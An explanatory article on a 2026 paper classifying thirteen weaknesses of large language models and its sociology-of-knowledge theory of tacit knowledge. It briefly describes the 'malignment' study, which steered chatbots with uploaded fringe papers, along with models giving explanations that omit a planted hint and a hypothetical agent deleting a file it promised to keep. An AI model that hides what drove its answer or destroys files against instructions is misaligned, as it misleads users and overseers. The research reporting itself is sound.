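# The 2026 AI &amp; Society paper on thirteen weaknesses of large language models

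## The paper, its authors and the systems it discusses

"More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge" is a paper by Harry Collins, Simon Thorne, Paul Newbury and Robert Evans about why AI chatbots fail as they do. The journal *AI & Society* published it on 16 June 2026. It discusses large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. ChatGPT is the best-known product that uses them. The authors sort the failures of LLMs into thirteen kinds, give an example of each, and trace them to one main cause, the source of the models' knowledge. People learn through socialisation, by growing up in a society and taking part in its groups, whereas an LLM learns from a corpus, the body of written text that its developers have assembled, much of it from the internet. The authors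 hope that their list is complete and ask readers to add whatever it misses.

Cardiff Metropolitan University followed with a press announcement, *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), on 3 August. In it, Thorne stated the paper's central claim that LLMs are very good at producing convincing language, which is different from genuine understanding. Thorne also said the authors want researchers, policymakers and developers to use their framework to assess AI systems and anticipate risks. One risk they have in mind is that whoever trains or modifies a model may shape its output to serve political, commercial or ideological ends.

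The journalist Mariusz Martynelis later covered the paper in *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know*, a Holistic News article that discussed it alongside *Turing's Mistake*, a book by the computer scientist Peter Denning. Denning faults two assumptions that Alan Turing made in 1950: that intelligence can exist apart from a body, and that a machine which successfully imitates a person in conversation counts as thinking. In Denning's view, both leave out tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. Martynelis's description of the paper follows the university's announcement almost point for point, including the quotation from Thorne, so it is not an independent check on the research. Martynelis also concluded that larger models bring human-like general intelligence no closer, and that permanently aligning advanced systems with human goals may prove impossible.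 Neither conclusion appears in the announcement.

### The authors and their other papers

Collins is a sociologist of science and an honorary professor at University College London. He has spent much of his career among physicists who search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein predicted. Collins, Grote and colleagues mention in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) that, after 45 years among these physicists, he has twice passed an "imitation game" on the subject, in which a member of one social group tries to pass for a member of another. He has also written about the limits of AI since the 1980s, when developers built AI systems by interviewing human experts and turning their answers into explicit rules.

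Evans is a professor at Cardiff University and has long collaborated with Collins. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) connects their joint research programme, Studies of Expertise and Experience, with a paper they published in 2002. Researchers in the programme hold that people acquire expertise by joining a community of experts. The other two authors have technical backgrounds. Thorne is a senior lecturer in computer science at Cardiff Metropolitan University, and Newbury is a director of the Cardiff company Yard Associates. All four work together in the Knowledge Observation Group, which Cardiff Metropolitan University describes as an internal research collaboration.

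The paper's line of argument began with the 2024 article, also published in *AI & Society*. Collins argued there that ChatGPT produces fabrications as fluently as facts because it has not had the early upbringing that gives people a moral sense, and that developers can only correct its behaviour afterwards. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, a paper for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argued that LLMs seem to grow cleverer largely because people keep writing down solutions, which the models then absorb. In the third companion paper, which the journal *AI and Ethics* has accepted, Collins and colleagues demonstrated what they call "malignment", the use of alignment tools to promote misleading content.

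Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among papers by strangers would be, since the same few people wrote them and cite one another throughout. Collins himself calls the number of self-citations in the 2024 article "pathological". Collins and Thorne ran their main test in April 2025, and the chatbot answers in the malignment study date from November 2025. Collins and Thorne's *Synthese* paper also cites a manuscript by Collins, Thorne, Evans and others, then under submission, titled "Large language models and human knowledge". This is probably the June paper under an earlier title. If so, its argument was developed well before publication.

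### How developers make an LLM

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose a model is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.20, and all other words together 0.10. The software around the model picks a word, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word. With a plain weighted draw, this model would name Sydney one time in five, in a sentence as well formed as the correct one. Always picking the most probable word would prevent this error, but it wouldn't help when the most probable word is itself wrong. Western University's *AI and Disinformation*, a page for teachers, gives this as the reason an LLM can present invented material with confidence: its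 training rewards the probable next word, which may not be the true one.

The probabilities come from training, which Collins describes for neural networks in general. The network begins with random guesses, and each time a guess turns out better or worse, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons act on one another. For an LLM the right answer is simply the next token in the corpus, so nobody has to mark the guesses by hand. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the text in the example continues with Canberra, the penalty is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the writer of that text had the capital wrong and put Sydney, the penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, and the adjustment pushes the model harder towards the mistake. The procedure has no separate test for truth,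 so it relies on true statements outnumbering false ones in the corpus, or at least fitting better with everything else there.

Developers repeat this on an enormous scale. By 2023, Google had reportedly trained its PaLM 2 model on 3.6 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the model before it, according to *Amplifying Limitations, Harms and Risks of Large Language Models* (2023). Most of the sentences that people type into a chatbot have never occurred before, so the network has to compute its probabilities from patterns that carry over to new text, rather than look them up in a table of word counts. Collins and Thorne write that LLMs depend "at base, on statistical relationships" in written discourse. That correctly describes the first stage of training, but it leaves open what a network must compute internally to predict well, and much of the disagreement about machine understanding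 is over that question.

Working one token at a time also causes difficulty whenever an answer has to satisfy some overall pattern. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.1*, a page from a computing course, gives the example of a request for a sentence whose sixth word is "flabbergast". Someone who starts the sentence without looking ahead can easily reach the fifth word and find that "flabbergast" no longer fits.

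### Post-training and everyday use

After this first stage, a network only continues text. Given a question, it might add three more, because lists of questions are common in the corpus. Developers therefore use post-training, which many people call alignment. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Companies also add written instructions and filters around the model. Collins regards all this as socialisation after the fact, while Collins and Thorne speak of corrections that people put in "by hand".

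Other techniques give the model information beyond what is in its weights, and the simplest is retrieval. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the input, so that the model predicts its answer from both the question and the passages. For the malignment study, Collins and colleagues took ten papers on each of two physics topics from viXra, a repository for work outside the scientific mainstream, and uploaded them to customised versions of ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They told each chatbot to treat its ten papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per topic, and uploading them and writing the instructions took a few more hours. The researchers did not change the model's weights, and a new user could not have seen what they had done.

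Developers have also trained models to write out their working before the answer. A model given 17 × 24 may first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then predict the result, 408, from text that already contains both parts. To improve this working, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Collins and Thorne included several of these reasoning models in their April 2025 panel of 20 LLMs, among them OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, as well as two versions from Google and Elon Musk's xAI that search at length before answering.

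An agent puts the model in a loop with other software. The model's output can include a request in a fixed format to search the web, run a program or change a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If a program the agent wrote crashes, the error message becomes part of the input for the next attempt.

These additions matter to Collins and Thorne's argument because the contrast between people who learn in society and models that learn from text fits the first stage of training best. Collins and Thorne know about the additions, and reply that developers can modify the basic design in many ways while corpus statistics remain central to the method. That seems right about how an LLM starts out, but less obviously right about the finished system, since a checked proof or a program's output can supply information that nobody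 had written down before. The additions do not answer the point about socialisation, because an agent that runs experiments on a computer still has no childhood and no colleagues. They do weaken any inference that a model can only return what people have already written because it learned from text.

### What the authors do not claim

Collins and Thorne say that the weaknesses they describe are no problem for LLMs as tools. Cardiff Metropolitan University also says that the findings do not diminish the models' usefulness, and that the authors want users to recognise the gap between human and machine intelligence so that they can use the technology safely. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that AI keeps producing startling breakthroughs, most of which critics had declared impossible. They do not deny that better designs, larger scale and better training improve the models. They attribute only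 some apparent gains to people's writing, such as when a model suddenly solves a puzzle after people have discussed it online.

Collins and Thorne do not try to define intelligence, and they leave open the possibility that human beings are themselves "meat machines". They write that LLMs are at worst very convincing "zombies", which appear to have human intelligence but lack any human-like understanding, and at best may actually have such understanding. They prefer not to explore which is true. Instead, they compare how people and LLMs acquire their abilities.

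Some of their other statements are hard to reconcile with this restraint. Collins and Thorne conclude the same paper by placing the intelligence "in the humans, not the LLMs", and they predict that LLM technology will not exceed human understanding. In the university's announcement, Thorne contrasts convincing language with genuine understanding, which also goes beyond a refusal to judge. Their evidence addresses the claim about the sources of knowledge, which does not depend on these stronger claims.

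The authors do not regard the gap as permanent either. Collins suggested in 2024 that LLMs might one day handle speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire the equivalent of an early upbringing. Collins and Thorne think speech could let a machine imitate human socialisation in a more structured way, though they warn that a constant flow of spoken input would be very hard to control. If it worked, they would like to use such machines to study socialisation through experiments that would be unethical on people.

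## The thirteen problems and how they are sorted

*More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026) opens with an account of where people get their knowledge, and then classifies what goes wrong in LLMs. The classification has three levels. At the top is one main cause, the sources from which an LLM gets its information. Below it are three groups of failures, which the authors divide into thirteen kinds:

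- failures of reflexivity, which means assessing one's own knowledge before making a claim (three kinds)
- failures in the way LLMs interact with humans (four kinds)
- simple technical mistakes (six kinds)

The paper's full text would not open, so the only individual problems covered below are those mentioned in the university's announcement or another of the group's papers.

By arranging the problems this way, the authors claim both that LLM failures come in these thirteen kinds and that the kinds share a main cause. Either claim could be true without the other. The claim about the cause rests on Collins's 2024 idea that human intelligence is collective, a property of societies rather than individuals. If that is right, someone who had read everything but never met another person would lack much of what other people know, and an LLM is in roughly that position. Calling the shared cause the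 main one leaves room for lesser causes, which matters for some of the technical mistakes.

### Kinds that other sources mention

Only one weakness comes with a number. Collins and Thorne write that LLMs are far easier to manipulate than the people in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because a model's output can be changed by overriding the program, without a cage of rats. They cite "Table 1, line 1(iii)" of the manuscript that was probably a draft of the June paper. They say the manuscript examines how people reflexively assess their own expertise before making a claim, which supports that guess because the reflexivity group covers the same subject.

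If the "1" stands for reflexivity, ease of manipulation is the last of that group's three kinds. But Collins and Thorne do not explain the numbering, the table may list something other than failures, and they may have changed it before publication. Reflexivity would also be a slightly surprising place for ease of manipulation. Someone who overrides a model is interacting with it, so a reader who knew only the group names would probably look under interaction with humans. Reflexivity could still fit, because a person ordered to believe nonsense can compare it with what they already know, and an LLM may have no such check.

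Cardiff Metropolitan University's announcement mentions three more weaknesses without numbering them: the "response imperative" (a model's tendency to answer whether or not it has a reliable basis), models' inability to tell when evidence is sufficient, and their openness to political, commercial or ideological influence. The last is close to the manipulation that Collins and Thorne describe. The university does not say whether these three are on the list or part of the explanation for it. Collins and Thorne also discuss overshadowing, in which a much-discussed standard answer displaces the details of the question, but they don't connect it to the classification.

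### Overlap between the groups

Thorne hopes that researchers and policymakers will use the framework to assess AI systems. For that purpose, two people looking at the same failure should put it in the same category. Invented citations are a good test because they are so familiar. A student might ask a chatbot for a journal article showing that short naps improve memory and get a plausible author, title, journal, year and page range for an article that does not exist.

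Someone who classifies this as a problem of reflexivity would argue that the chatbot failed before it wrote any of the citation, because it didn't check whether it had such a reference. A librarian given the same request would notice that no article came to mind and would go and look for one.

Placing the problem under interaction with humans is just as defensible, because a false reference does little harm unless someone believes it. The student asked for an article, not whether the chatbot could find one, and post-training tends to reinforce the answers that people prefer. The student then took a well-formed citation as a sign that the article existed, since until recently people seldom saw such citations for articles that didn't exist.

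A programmer might call the same citation a technical mistake and explain it without referring to the student or the model's lack of an upbringing. The model produces the citation piece by piece. If each of its five parts has a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the parts before it are right, the chance that the whole citation is right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

The main cause also applies, because academics learn from supervisors and colleagues that inventing a source is disgraceful, while a corpus mostly shows what citations look like. All four descriptions can be true of one event, so the groups look more like aspects of a failure than separate categories.

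The overlap matters because the diagnoses lead to different repairs. The reflexivity diagnosis suggests training models to decline, while the interaction diagnosis suggests warning students or redesigning the page where they read the answer. The technical diagnosis suggests software that looks up each reference in a library catalogue and deletes those it cannot find. This check would remove the invented article, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from citing a real article that has nothing to do with naps, and such errors would be evidence for the reflexivity diagnosis. A sorting rule could therefore file each failure under the change that would have prevented it.

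Collins and colleagues report a real failure that is equally hard to classify. They asked a panel of LLMs to write a physics journal article about a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. The discovery is impossible because a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and a system with such a massive black hole would emit waves at too low a frequency for LIGO to detect. One or two of the models caught the neutron star error, and none caught the frequency error. An LLM that simply writes the article accepts a user's false premise, makes a claim without assessing its basis, and fails to compare 10 with 2.5.

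This case also fits poorly with the main cause. The limit on neutron stars is textbook astronomy, so it was almost certainly in the models' training text, yet the models failed to apply it. The point about frequency is closer to what someone working in the field would know, and it fits Collins and colleagues' explanation better. They acknowledge that such a prompt takes expertise to devise and lies outside mainstream discussion, so they do not find the result very surprising.

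One response to overlap is to give up separate kinds altogether. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with a formal definition. For a given case h, let P_AI(h) be the set of propositions that the LLM arrives at, and P_human(h) the set that people would derive from the proper source. Then:

Failure(h) ⟺ there is a proposition p in P_AI(h) that is not in P_human(h).

In one example, a company's documents set out a restrictive refund policy, so a chatbot fails if it promises anything else. In another, a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna uses its general knowledge to answer a question outside its job, when it should have replied that it handles only Klarna's services. By this definition, the Klarna answer is the same structural failure as the false refund promise, even if the answer is true. The definition also covers the invented citation.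 But it doesn't help in choosing a repair, and it doesn't cover omissions. A chatbot that left out a warning about a dangerous drug would pass, and so would one that never asserted anything.

### "Fundamental" weaknesses and "simple technical mistakes"

Cardiff Metropolitan University's announcement calls all thirteen weaknesses "fundamental", but the paper's abstract describes six of them as simple technical mistakes. The university may just have wanted a stronger word. Thorne's statement in the announcement is more careful, tracing "many of the weaknesses", though not all, to the difference between machine learning and human socialisation.

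The two descriptions are compatible if "simple" refers to the mistake and "fundamental" to its cause. A child may get an easy sum wrong because they haven't grasped what numbers are. But on this reading, all six must stem from the sources of information, and some well-known LLM mistakes don't obviously do so. For example, a fully socialised person who had to start talking without looking ahead would have as much trouble as an LLM in making "flabbergast" the sixth word of a sentence. The difficulty seems to come from the procedure, so better socialisation would not help.

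One way to decide whether a weakness is fundamental is to see whether the mistake disappears when developers change the procedure but leave the source of information alone. If a model can put "flabbergast" in the right place just by drafting and revising its sentence, the weakness was not fundamental in any useful sense. Collins and Thorne expect particular errors to disappear as people write about them or developers correct them by hand, but they expect new kinds of questions to keep producing new failures. So passing the examples in the paper isn't enough. Better evidence would come from new questions of the same kind, written after the model's training ended. "Fundamental" would be the right word if the error rate on these questions held steady from one generation of models to the next, but not if it fell towards zero.

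The choice of word matters in practice to the people Thorne wants to reach. A hospital can reasonably wait for the next version if it regards a weakness as a technical mistake, but it has to design its procedures around any weakness it regards as fundamental.

### Other classifications

Collins and Thorne had already ordered the failures differently in their *Synthese* paper, by how much people have written about a subject. At one end is talk among experts that nobody has written down, which LLMs cannot access. Next come subjects on which the written record is thin or divided, where Collins and Thorne expect haphazard answers. Subjects on which writers nearly agree should produce sound answers. At the far end, the standard discussion is so dominant that overshadowing sets in and errors return. Unlike a list of kinds, this ordering lets people predict where a model will go wrong before anyone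 asks the question. It helps less with failures that depend on who is asking or who configured the model.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes from outside the group, though Collins and colleagues cite it among work on how LLMs simulate judgement or appear to be authorities. As its title indicates, it identifies differences between human and artificial intelligence. These are not a rival count to the thirteen problems, because one difference can lead to many kinds of bad answer, and one bad answer, such as the student's invented citation, can reflect several differences.

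Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) also offer a more detailed alternative in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, deriving failures from four "structural asymmetries" between LLMs and people. Their subject is narrower than the June paper's. They deal with "learning by thinking", in which a person or a model gains insight by explaining and reasoning, without new information from outside. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

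The asymmetry closest to the reflexivity group is that the same network both writes an answer and criticises it. In people, the processes that monitor an answer are at least partly separate from those that produce it. A model's criticism has the same blind spots as its answers, so an early error can spread through the later steps, and further rounds of reflection may only increase the model's confidence in it. Han and colleagues add that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what led to its answer. They cite experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt, and the models often adopted it and then gave explanations that never mentioned it. The general idea of poor reflexivity already predicts such problems, but Han and colleagues also offer a mechanism for them.

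The paper also finds an asymmetry between models and people in how they learn from their own output. When developers train successive models on text that earlier models wrote, rare material drops out and the output becomes less varied, which is known as model collapse. Errors from one round of training can also enter the next model's weights. People who learn by thinking keep checking their thoughts against perception and against other people. This part of the scheme is closest to the paper's claim about socialisation.

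The remaining asymmetries don't obviously match the names of the three groups. People imagine physical events using their senses and their experience of movement, whereas a model works them out in words and symbols. Han and colleagues think this is why LLMs make mistakes about space and physical causes. Reasoning at length also takes a model a lot of computation. In one method, researchers sampled 40 lines of reasoning for each problem and took the most common answer, which required roughly 40 times the sampling computation of a single attempt. Calling this a failure stretches the word, since the extra computation doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

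Han and colleagues insist that these failures "are not isolated technical defects". They also derive predictions from the asymmetries, which makes their claim more open to refutation than a list of kinds would be. For instance, a model given a fixed number of revisions should improve more when it can see the result of running its program than when it has only its own criticism. When two problems have identical logic, but one uses abstract symbols and the other describes objects in space, the model should do worse on the physical version, and drawing more samples should help more on the symbolic one. Han and colleagues have not run these tests, but they accept that contrary results would count against their account.

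Han and colleagues, like Collins and Thorne, explain LLM failures by a lack of contact with something outside the model, but they differ over what that something has to be. For Han and colleagues, it can be an answer key or a program that crashes. One of their examples is Voyager, an LLM-based agent that plays the video game *Minecraft* and revises its programs when the game reports errors. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, with no involvement from society beyond the writing that had trained the model. Collins and Thorne hold that LLMs fail as soon as people ask new kinds of question that the written corpus does not discuss. The two accounts lead to different predictions about questions that are new but have checkable answers. Han and colleagues would expect checking to help a great deal, while Collins and Thorne would expect failure, except in fields where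 the methods are already close to settled.

### Is the list complete?

The authors hope that their thirteen kinds are exhaustive. A failure that a competent reader, using the definitions, could not place under any of them would show that they are not. This would be true even if the failure fit into one of the three groups, because almost any malfunction of a computer program can be called a technical mistake.

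Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* describes a longer list, *Psychopathia Machinalis*, in which the AI researchers Nell Watson and Ali Hessami draw analogies with human psychology. Its range, from hallucinated answers to complete misalignment with human values and aims, is more of a challenge to the list of thirteen than its length, since anyone can make a list longer by dividing its items. Suppose an agent repeats an instruction to keep a file in its written working, then deletes the file with its next command. Reflexivity does not cover this, because the agent has made no claim to knowledge, and calling it a technical mistake assumes that it was an accident. The authors could attribute it to LLMs' lack of a moral upbringing, but this would explain it by the main cause without placing it among the thirteen problems.

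The work of Han and colleagues suggests two other possible additions. The first is model collapse, which happens during training, over several generations of models, and may be well advanced before any user has asked a question. It concerns sources of information, so the authors could add it without changing the rest of their scheme. The second is failure among models. Han and colleagues recommend having several agents review one another's reasoning, but warn that agents built from the same model may share the same errors. If five copies of a model approve a false result because they share a blind spot, the fault lies in an interaction between models, whereas the authors' interaction group is about dealings with humans.

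The paper's thirteen examples cannot show whether the list is complete, because the authors chose each one to illustrate a kind. A fairer test would use a random sample of failures collected by someone else. If all n failures in the sample fit the list, the true share of failures outside it could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That upper limit is about 3 per cent for a sample of a hundred failures and about 1 per cent for three hundred.

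Having a second person sort the same cases independently would test the overlaps between groups. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the two sorters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agreed on 70 per cent of cases and 20 per cent was expected by chance, κ would be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The list could do well on the first test and badly on this one, because both sorters would find a group for the student's invented citation but might well choose different ones.

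## How people acquire knowledge, according to the authors

*More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* claims that the models' weaknesses have one main cause. This claim depends on a theory about where people get their knowledge. Collins developed most of the theory over some fifty years, largely by watching physicists at work. According to the theory, groups hold much of the knowledge that people have never put into words, and newcomers acquire it by spending time in the group, mainly through talk.

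### Tacit knowledge and its kinds

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among thousands but usually can't say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Harry Collins's work, points out that the remark could mean either that nobody has put the knowledge into words yet or that nobody ever could. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins dealt with this ambiguity by classifying tacit knowledge according to what stops people from writing it down. Monoskop's web page about the book, *Harry Collins*, gives short definitions.

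Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. An expert may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that a newcomer lacks it. A cook who writes "bake until done" on a recipe card could say more, but has never needed to.

Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi did find a rule for balancing. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 10 degrees, the radius is roughly 15 metres, and doubling the speed quadruples it. People don't ride by calculating this radius, though Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might. He concludes that the obstacle to riding this way lies in human bodies and brains and has little to do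 with the task.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals draw on it by living among the members. The rules of a language are the usual example. Collins and Thorne mention greetings, which people have to adjust to the situation. Someone who repeats a greeting exactly in a different setting may seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign. A cyclist in traffic needs this kind of knowledge as well as balance, because drivers treat cyclists differently from one city to the next.

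Collins calls relational tacit knowledge weak, somatic medium and collective strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit. His case against LLMs rests mainly on the collective kind. A model can learn relational knowledge from text once someone writes it down, and a chatbot doesn't need somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to Collins's whole scheme on the grounds that it classifies tasks rather than what people know about them. If an engineer builds a robot that rides a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, Collins counts bicycle riding as less tacit than before, even though nothing has changed for the human rider. This matters for LLMs because a machine may be able to do in another way what people do tacitly, so human experts' reliance on tacit knowledge doesn't by itself prove that a machine needs it too.

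*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows one such route. The researchers used 700 exchanges between maths tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o infer the experts' decision steps from examples, then gave those steps to people who had never tutored maths. These people's replies came closer to the experts' in quality than those of people given steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. GPT-4o also scored the replies, which is a weakness, though experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. In Collins's terms the knowledge was relational, since it ended up in words. But the experts had not put it into words as usefully themselves, and the model recovered it from a written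 record of their behaviour.

Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" differently. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adopts Martin Davies's definition, in which tacit knowledge consists of rules that a system represents only implicitly but that still cause its behaviour, and argues that LLMs can acquire it. This is compatible with Collins's view, because a network could contain such rules and still lack what a community knows. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) includes a counterpart to Davies's implicit rules and also agrees with Collins and Thorne that collective tacit knowledge is held by communities.

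### The TEA laser

Collins found his best-known example in 1970, when he was looking for a topic for his master's dissertation and met scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. The transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, sends an electrical discharge through gas at ordinary air pressure. The discharge needs to spread evenly, but at that pressure it tends to collapse into a spark-like arc. Making the pulse very short prevents this because an arc has no time to form. A Canadian defence laboratory had a working model early in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of military secrecy.

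In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped involved people moving for a long period.

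In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one reason for the failures. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge and releases it quickly. The circuit diagram correctly shows a wire, or lead, from the capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but it doesn't show where to put the capacitor. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, which would require a long lead. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode and copied the frame.

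The lead's length mattered because a longer wire has more inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. When a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through an inductance L, the current peaks after about (π/2)√(LC). Suppose the capacitance is 0.02 microfarads and the lead has an inductance of one microhenry per metre, which is typical for a wire. Ignoring the rest of the circuit, the current would peak after about 220 billionths of a second with a one-metre lead and about 70 billionths with a ten-centimetre lead, although the diagram shows both leads as the same line.

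Collins and Thorne stress that a builder could copy the frame without understanding any of this, although its inventor was probably thinking about inductance. Scientists did not generally recognise why the arrangement worked, or describe it in writing, until later. Collins and Thorne regard this as the normal history of relational tacit knowledge. A successful practice spreads by contact, then people explain it and write it down, and by then researchers are trying something else that nobody has written down.

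*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge at all. If builders kept the lead short only because they were copying a frame, nobody knew that the lead's length mattered. One could reply that they knew how to build a working laser, and keeping the lead short was part of that skill. The disagreement hardly matters for the argument about LLMs, because either way the text lacked what a reader needed.

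The 1974 study also found that scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. Those competing with other laboratories would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Contact with other laboratories didn't guarantee success either. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to work and gave up. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and found the job impossible. Yet a second British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one made a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

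The Canadian inventors of the TEA laser had nobody to visit. They succeeded by trial and error, although others had told them, in writing and in speech, that the principle could not work. People can therefore get unwritten knowledge by experimenting as well as by joining a group. The case is good evidence that the literature was not enough, but weaker evidence that only socialisation could have supplied the missing knowledge.

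### The fractal model of society

Collins uses a fractal model to describe how groups such as the laser builders fit into society. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole. In his 2024 article, Collins compares society to a cauliflower, which consists of florets made of smaller florets. Gravitational wave physicists are a group within physicists, who are a group within scientists, who are a group within society. Each group has its own language and practices. The model is fractal because people join a group in the same way at every level, by immersing themselves in it. Unlike a floret, a person can belong to many groups at once, such as physicists, parents and bird spotters.

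The top level consists of abilities that nearly everyone in the society shares. These include fluency in the native language, a sense of right and wrong and of clean and dirty, and, in Western societies, a basic understanding of democracy.

Members of a group, in Collins's sense, share tacit knowledge. People with brown hair are not a group because they have nothing tacit in common, and anyone could pass for one of them in a written exchange by lying. Convincing a plumber that you are a plumber is much harder. Collins compares a person to a molecule whose atoms are the groups that person has joined. He thinks AI researchers overestimate how much knowledge the brain creates, when it mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it.

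Collins divides socialisation into stages, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. Primary socialisation takes place in the family or local tribe, where a child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts. Secondary socialisation takes place at school, where the child learns written language and early technical concepts. Tertiary socialisation, in higher education or an apprenticeship, gives people the language and skills of a specialism. People who enter a specialist group therefore already have a native language and years of practice in dealing with others, so a physics student, for example, doesn't have to learn from physicists what it means to tell the truth.

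Collins thinks a family closely resembles a small team at the frontier of research. In both, people learn about things that are new to them, in a small group that depends on trust, meets face to face and is careful about admitting strangers. He suggests that a baby learns that the world is stable, and that some statements are true, because its parents always use the same word for the same object. If they called a rattle a "dummy" one day and a "dog" the next, the child might never learn to name anything. Collins thinks a moral compass also begins this way.

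He presents the part about babies as speculation and doesn't support it with studies of child development. His evidence about research teams is much stronger, since it comes from decades of fieldwork. He also accepts that upbringing isn't enough. Researchers tried to teach human language to the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, but neither ape got very far, almost certainly because both lacked the right brain and speech anatomy.

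### Why learning from the internet is not socialisation

According to Collins, an LLM enters this sequence late in secondary socialisation, when a person can already read, without having gone through any of the earlier stages. He describes it as born into a body of text rather than a society.

Collins thinks LLMs lack, above all, restrictions on what they learn from. A family shows a child one way of describing the world, and a research team works from one set of assumptions. Without human intervention, an LLM would take in every opinion on the internet and compute probabilities from them all. Collins thinks this works brilliantly for learning to write English, because nearly everyone who writes English online is fluent. But it fails for the content of what people write, because they disagree and many are wrong or trying to mislead.

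The amount of text supporting an opinion is also a poor guide to its standing. In ordinary life, a family with very unusual values tends to stay isolated, and the people around it don't reinforce those values. Online, the same views can attract followers and money, and the people who hold them are often the most active. Collins also objects to the common description of the internet as the sum of human knowledge, because it leaves out much of what people know and includes much that isn't knowledge.

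Collins argues that a lack of socialisation would cause trouble even in a conscious being. Collins imagines a newborn baby, fully conscious and miraculously able to read, whose only upbringing is access to the entire internet. With nobody to tell it what to read or believe, the baby, like an LLM, would form no stable picture of the world. The thought experiment is a reply to some critics' simpler explanation, that LLMs go wrong because they are not conscious and don't understand what words mean.

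The thought experiment separates the two explanations, but its result is an intuition about a case that nobody can test. A baby that read widely enough might notice which sources contradict themselves, or which ones other sources rely on. Collins writes that values central to a society and those of outliers "all look the same on the internet". He allows that they may differ statistically, but sees no guarantee that the statistics match their social standing. Evidence can show how well they match, and one of his own examples suggests that they sometimes match quite well. He has published about 250 works, but Google Scholar listed 503 items under his name. About 40 of the extra items had a single citation and the rest had none. Ignoring items with fewer than two citations would have removed all the extra ones, though perhaps also some of his genuine but neglected papers.

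### The paper that physicists ignored

A better test is whether text contains what experts use to tell serious work from fringe work. Collins and Thorne base much of their argument on a study of this question, which Collins reported in *Rejecting knowledge claims*. In late 2010, a university physicist whom he calls John Clapham sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. Clapham argued that detectors such as LIGO could never detect gravitational waves. They compare beams of light that travel through a vacuum, and he thought an effect would appear only if the light travelled through a material. If he was right, physicists had wasted a billion dollars. The paper looked entirely professional, and one specialist praised its text, equations and figures.

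Collins emailed it to twelve gravitational wave physicists and asked what they would do with it. Ten replied. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of the author and none knew the paper. None of them intended to study it further. Only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds, because it disagreed with calculations he had done years before. The others relied at least partly on other signs, which Collins condensed into eight reasons. Most of these leave some trace in papers and reference lists:

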